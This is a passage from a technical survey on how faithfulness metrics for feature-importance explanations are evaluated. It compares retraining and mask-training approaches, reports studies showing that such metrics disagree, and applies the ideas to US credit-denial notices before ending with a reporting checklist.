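The tuned copy is still a different model. On CIFAR-100, removing a tenth of the pixels cut the original ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the copy's accuracy stayed at 73.0%. Copies tuned with larger masks agreed less often with the original. Tuning can also bring back the problem of substitutes. If the clinic tuned a copy of g₁ with x1 sometimes masked, the copy would learn to use x2 in those cases. Removing x1 would then have little effect on the copy, although it has a large effect on g₁.

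### Training the model to expect gaps

Model builders can avoid testing a separately retrained model by training the original model with masked inputs before anyone uses it. Hase and colleagues propose this for text classifiers. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Because the same model makes the predictions and is tested, a removal test can evaluate an explanation of a single decision, whereas ROAR can only evaluate a method over a whole data set.

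Across six data sets, the extra copies lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average but made the models much better at handling random deletions, by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement value also mattered much less, with almost no difference between masking words, cutting them out and setting their internal vectors to zero.

The explanations often scored worse on these models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points, and that of the best rationales from a random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier scores were inflated, because it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs unlike those it was trained on. Training with masks may instead have led the models to use backup evidence, so that they depended less on any one set of words. Either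 way, Hase and colleagues are right that higher scores are no reason to prefer the ordinary model.

The table compares the options.

| Approach | Model under test | Extra training | Fault it removes | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new model for each method and share removed | Full retraining each time | Unfamiliar inputs | Substitutes, leaked labels, negative scores |
| Recursive ROAR | A series of new models | Full retraining at each step, in sequence | Most substitutes | Some leaked labels |
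| KAFT-C | The original with a new last layer | Brief tuning for each method and share kept | Most of the cost, and removal that spares negative scores | Leaked labels |
| F-Fidelity | One tuned copy | One tuning for all methods | Training on masks that reveal the label | Substitutes learned during tuning |
| Training with masks | The model in use | Extra copies during the original training | The gap between the model explained and the model tested | A small loss of accuracy |

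If a model has not been trained yet, masking features during training is the most attractive option, because it reduces accuracy only slightly and every later test runs on the model being explained. For a model already in use, F-Fidelity and KAFT-C stay closer to the original than ROAR does. An outside auditor who can only send inputs and read the scores cannot use any of the five methods, since they all require training data and either a copy of the model or the means to train one.

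## When the metrics disagree, and how to choose between them

Even when a model has been trained to handle missing features, the choice of metric can still decide which explanation scores better. On the flu model, explanation B, (0, 0, 0.2), scores better on tests that remove one feature at a time, while explanation A, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), scores better on the deletion test. The flu model is tiny, and its interchangeable fever features make disagreement likely. Several teams have checked whether the metrics also disagree on real networks.

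### Reliability checks from psychology

Psychologists often can't verify that a test measures the right thing, but they can check whether its results are consistent. A consistent test may still measure the wrong thing, but an inconsistent one can't be valid. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to faithfulness metrics. They used one network, which was 86% accurate on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 10,000 test images. They scored four explanation methods, plus an edge filter that doesn't use the network at all, with three metrics:

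- AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, where higher is better
- AOPC with the least important pixels removed first, where lower is better
- Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation test, on 100 randomly chosen pixels.

They treated each photograph as a rater who ranks the explanation methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well raters agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

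Alpha is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. In the table, AOPC covers 100 removed pixels.

| Metric | Average colour, edge filter included | Average colour, edge filter left out | Random colours, edge filter left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
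| Correlation test | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the whole study was 0.48, and part of that came from the edge filter's consistently low rank.

An accurate metric can have a low alpha if SHAP explains some photographs better and plain gradients explain others better. But when alpha is low, someone who picks the method with the best average AOPC can't expect it to be the best one for the next photograph.

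The conflict between removal orders is harder to justify. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input or SHAP ranked first, depending on the replacement colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input ranked last.

They suggest two causes. The first is that an edge filter gives low scores to areas of flat colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little information. The second is negative scores, which gradient × input and SHAP both produce. Removing their lowest-scoring pixels first removes the evidence against the predicted class, which should raise the network's score. But the network was already at least 99% confident on 59% of the photographs, so its score could barely rise on those. On the 1,600 photographs where it was less confident,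 both methods beat a random order.

The researchers also correlated the metrics' scores across photographs for each explanation method. Scores from the correlation test and from AOPC with the most important pixels replaced first had correlations between 0.00 and 0.34. Even AOPC scores computed with two different replacement colours correlated only moderately, at 0.57 to 0.77.

When the least important pixels are removed first, a lower AOPC is better, so agreement with the other metrics should produce a negative correlation. The correlation test's values of −0.09 to −0.22 therefore indicate slight agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as a sign of inconsistency. The two AOPC orders had a correlation of +0.77 for SHAP, which means that SHAP tended to do badly on one when it did well on the other. This may reflect the photographs more than SHAP, because a photograph whose score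 falls quickly whichever pixels are removed first will have a high AOPC in both orders.

### Dummy explanations that score well

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness. They applied nine explanation methods to 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, and to 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one. They also included three dummy explanations: random numbers, an edge filter, and a blob of importance in the middle of every picture.

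The study used Kendall's τ to find redundant metrics. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs of explanation methods that two metrics rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ above 0.9 means that the metrics agree on more than 95% of pairs, so one of them may be unnecessary. In all three experiments, τ was at least 0.94 between two measures of how concentrated an explanation map is.

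No two faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation in all three experiments. Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation and the single-feature correlation test had correlations with each other of 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet, but not a significant one on CIFAR-10. With so few explanation methods to rank, a moderate correlation can easily miss significance, so this doesn't show that the metrics are unrelated.

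The replacement value mattered here too. The τ between pixel flipping and one of the monotonicity tests was −0.67 when the replacement was white and −0.01 when it was a colour drawn from the image's own range. The τ between pixel flipping's own rankings under different replacement values was sometimes below 0.2. Selectivity, a similar test that removes square patches, was much steadier, with τ above 0.85.

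No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Pixel flipping and selectivity ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. The monotonicity test ranked the central blob first on one data set and last on another.

Stassin and colleagues expected a reliable metric to rank the dummies at the bottom. That is reasonable for random numbers, but less so for the blob. People usually photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a central blob may well cover the pixels that the network relies on. A high score for the blob could therefore be correct, even though the blob isn't derived from the network.

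A different check can catch such maps. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting whether an explanation changes when someone replaces the network's weights with random ones. The edge map and the blob would fail this check because they would stay the same. But a random map would pass because it changes every time anyway, as Stassin and colleagues found with a similar test, so neither kind of check is enough by itself.

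Shanklin and colleagues cite two more comparisons. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) measured how often each metric scores a faithful explanation above a random one. Barr and colleagues (2023) found that the same explanation can count as faithful under one metric and unfaithful under another.

### Testing the metrics on decision trees

None of these experiments had a correct explanation to compare with. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to supply one by using decision trees as the models. Their pictures contain circles, squares and crosses, and the tree predicts a number that depends on how many of each there are. A tree tests one pixel after another, so anyone can read off which pixels led to a prediction. The researchers took those pixels, weighted by impurity, as the correct explanation. Impurity measures how mixed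 the training examples are, and trees use it to choose their tests.

They then scored this explanation with four metrics, on 2,000 pictures with black backgrounds and 2,000 with textured ones. The table gives the averages.

| Metric | Value they took as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Single-feature correlation test | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
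| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use, especially for medical tasks. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to out-of-distribution inputs. This explanation fits three of the metrics, since a black patch looks strange on a texture but changes nothing on a black background, but it doesn't fit AOPC, whose results barely changed.

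One objection is that decision trees are a poor guide to neural networks. A tree's output jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold, and its explanation consists of isolated pixels, whereas an image network responds to local patterns. Tomsett and colleagues had tried something similar in early experiments, using very simple models and images generated by rules, but abandoned it because the results didn't match those from more complex models and data.

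One can reply that a metric that fails on an easy case deserves less trust on a hard one. This is a good argument if the metric and the correct explanation answer the same question. Here they don't, and the flu model shows why. One tree for that model works as follows:

1. Test x1. If it is 1, test x3 and output 0.9 or 0.7.
2. If x1 is 0, test x2. If that is 1, test x3 and output 0.9 or 0.7.
3. If x1 and x2 are both 0, test x3 and output 0.3 or 0.1.

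For the input (1, 1, 1), this tree tests only x1 and x3, so its correct explanation gives x2 a score of zero. A second tree that swaps the roles of x1 and x2 would give the same output for all eight inputs, but its correct explanation would give x1 a score of zero instead. A metric that compares only outputs can't distinguish the two trees, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is correct for which tree.

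Neither explanation can get a perfect 1 on the single-feature correlation test, because each gives x1 and x2 different scores even though removing either feature alone has no effect. A result below 1 can therefore come from a difference between the tree's computation and its behaviour, without any error in the metric.

The target of 1 for AOPC is also wrong. Edin and colleagues showed that the highest possible AOPC depends on the model and the input. On the flu model, the maximum is 0.467.

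These experiments show that the four metrics don't recover a tree's path, but that isn't enough to judge the metrics for all practical uses. A better test would use real networks where we already know part of what drives the predictions. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol of this kind for text, developed by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers plant a shortcut word in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether explanation methods rank it near the top. The same setup could be used to test whether metrics give better scores to explanations that rank the word highly.

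### Three readings of a disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues define the kind of disagreement that matters most to someone choosing an explanation. Two metrics reverse a ranking if, for some model and input, there are two explanations e and e′ of the same output such that

- the first metric scores e as strictly more faithful than e′
- the second metric scores e′ as strictly more faithful than e.

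One example is enough for two metrics to count as reversing each other, so a reversal shows that they aren't interchangeable but doesn't show how often they conflict. By this definition, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all reverse each other.

Such a disagreement can have different causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Reading | Why the metrics disagree | What would help |
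|---|---|---|
| Noisy measurement | They estimate one quantity, with errors | Larger samples and better procedures |
| Rival concepts | People disagree about which facts make an explanation faithful, such as the model's computation or its behaviour | An argument about what faithfulness means |
| Different claims | They test different statements about the model's behaviour | Deciding which statement the explanation has to support |

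Noise explains some of the results. Tomsett and colleagues ran the correlation test on only 100 pixels per image, and their random replacement colours added more noise. But chance can't explain the reversal between removal orders, which also occurred with a fixed replacement colour. A better explanation is that the two orders test different claims, one that the top-ranked pixels matter and the other that the bottom-ranked pixels don't.

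Stassin and colleagues found that two metrics that test similar claims agreed well on ImageNet, as the third reading predicts, but less well on CIFAR-10. The claims were the same on both datasets, so the weaker agreement on CIFAR-10 must come from the procedure, the data or the small number of explanation methods.

Much of the metrics' shortfall in the decision-tree study may arise because the study and the metrics define a correct explanation differently, rather than from measurement error. The study treats each metric as an estimate of the distance to the correct explanation, which it takes to be a description of the tree's computation, but the metrics test the tree's behaviour.

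The replacement value can belong to either the first reading or the third. If a test is meant to show what happens without a feature, the choice between grey and white is a source of error, but if someone wants to know what happens when a camera's pixels fail and turn black, black is part of the claim. Shanklin and colleagues leave this open, since it depends on the setting.

### Ratings by people

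Metric scores could also differ from the ratings of people who read the explanations. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, to rate explanations of image classifiers on a five-point scale. Five people rated each explanation. The questions included whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it, and whether it was easy to understand.

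The researchers compared ratings of saliency maps with a faithfulness score, which is higher when altering the important pixels changes the prediction more and altering the others changes it less. They used four kinds of replacement pixels. For the question about matching one's own explanation, the correlation was 0.11 with black patches and 0.03 with ROAD, which fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. Across all six questions, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.11. Even at 0.11, one measure accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other.

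Random answers probably aren't the reason, because individual raters mostly agreed with the most common rating for each explanation, although that rating includes their own vote. The ratings were also more closely related to another automatic measure, stability. Maps that changed more when the researchers added noise to the image tended to get lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.26 on the question about matching the rater's own explanation.

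The low agreement doesn't discredit the metrics, because the raters saw the image, the prediction and the explanation, but not what the network had relied on. If the network relied on the snow behind a husky, a map that highlights the snow should get a low rating from them and a high faithfulness score.

This result doesn't discredit the ratings either, because people need explanations they can understand. Kazmierczak and colleagues regard the ratings and the metrics as complementary. But the result doesn't show that the metrics work, since a metric that produced random numbers would also be unrelated to the ratings. The calculation also pools several networks and data sets, and removal scores from different networks aren't directly comparable, so ratings and scores might agree better within a single network.

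An experiment by Kazmierczak and colleagues shows the risk of relying on ratings alone. They trained a network to predict the ratings and used it to steer RISE's maps. When they optimised only the predicted rating, the maps began to highlight spurious regions and omit other regions. In a milder experiment, they picked the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image. Those explanations had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 over all the methods. They take this as evidence that explanations can be made more appealing without becoming less faithful, but both averages are so close to zero that the explanations had little faithfulness to lose.

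### Reasons for refusing credit

If the metrics test different claims, the purpose of the explanation should help us choose between them. Shanklin and colleagues try this approach on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. Each notice must state the "principal reasons" for the decision, under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B sets out the details.

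According to the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. In effect, these rules require faithfulness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation doesn't require any particular method of choosing the reasons.

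Congress intended the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants learn where they fell short and spot errors in their records. In 2025 the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on decisions made by complex algorithms, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

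1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant won't repay.
4. Name the k factors with the largest values.

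This procedure selects reasons rather than grading them, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a faithfulness metric. For a notice N that names k factors,

faithfulness of N = corr(fall in score when the factors in D change to the reference, share of N's factors that are in D)

The metric is a version of Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, computed over random groups D of the m factors. Each group of size s is drawn with probability proportional to 1/(C(m, s)·s·(m − s)), where C(m, s) is the number of groups of that size. Among notices of the same length, the one that lists the factors with the largest Shapley values always has the highest correlation.

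In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the first two factors, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries.

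The next table compares three possible notices. We can apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to them by changing factors to the reference instead of deleting words.

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments, short history | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
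| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The first notice does better on Shapley values and sufficiency, but the second does better on comprehensiveness. Changing the short history to the reference removes the whole joint effect of 4, while its Shapley value includes only half of that effect.

The choice could matter a lot to the applicant. If her log-odds must fall by 3.5 for approval, fixing either her history or her credit use would be enough, but fixing only her missed payments or only the inquiries would not. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice based on Shapley values gives her no reason to check it.

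This seems to favour ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone. But if either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, that ranking might leave both out of the notice, just as explanation B gives both signs of fever a zero.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting leaves one choice open but supports using a reference close to the standard for approval, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The researchers at Wells Fargo allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. With such a strong profile as the reference, a short credit history could rank first even if most people who barely qualify have equally short ones.

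The regulation supports this choice less strongly than its purpose suggests. Its official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other compares her with all applicants, including those the lender refused.

The setting doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Shapley values are appropriate if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but the rules don't require that reading. A lender that uses Shapley values needs to argue for that reading and explain how the resulting notices help applicants. Shanklin and colleagues leave the metric's other parts, including its use of a correlation, for future work.

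### What to report with a result

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use importance scores. It covers the explanation itself, including the output it explains, the reference values, the number of samples and the random seeds. It also asks for at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability. For the faithfulness result, the evidence on how metrics disagree suggests stating five things:

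- **The claim tested.** "The prediction depends on these features" and "these features are enough for the prediction" need different metrics. Averaging the two results would hide which claim failed.
- **The replacement value.** It changed the rankings in both studies of image metrics, so a result should include at least one alternative, unless the purpose determines the value.
- **The set sizes.** Going from one removed feature to two was enough to reverse the comprehensiveness ranking of A and B.
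- **A random control.** Random features, in sets of the same size, show how much of the effect any removal would have had on that model.
- **The spread.** An average can hide large differences between inputs. When comparing two methods, it helps to report how often each one wins.

For explanation A, the result could read: "We tested whether the flu score depends on the two top-ranked features. Setting both to 0 lowered the score by 0.6. Across all three possible pairs of features, the score fell by 0.33 on average, with a range of 0.2 to 0.6. We tested one patient, so we don't know how much the result varies between patients."
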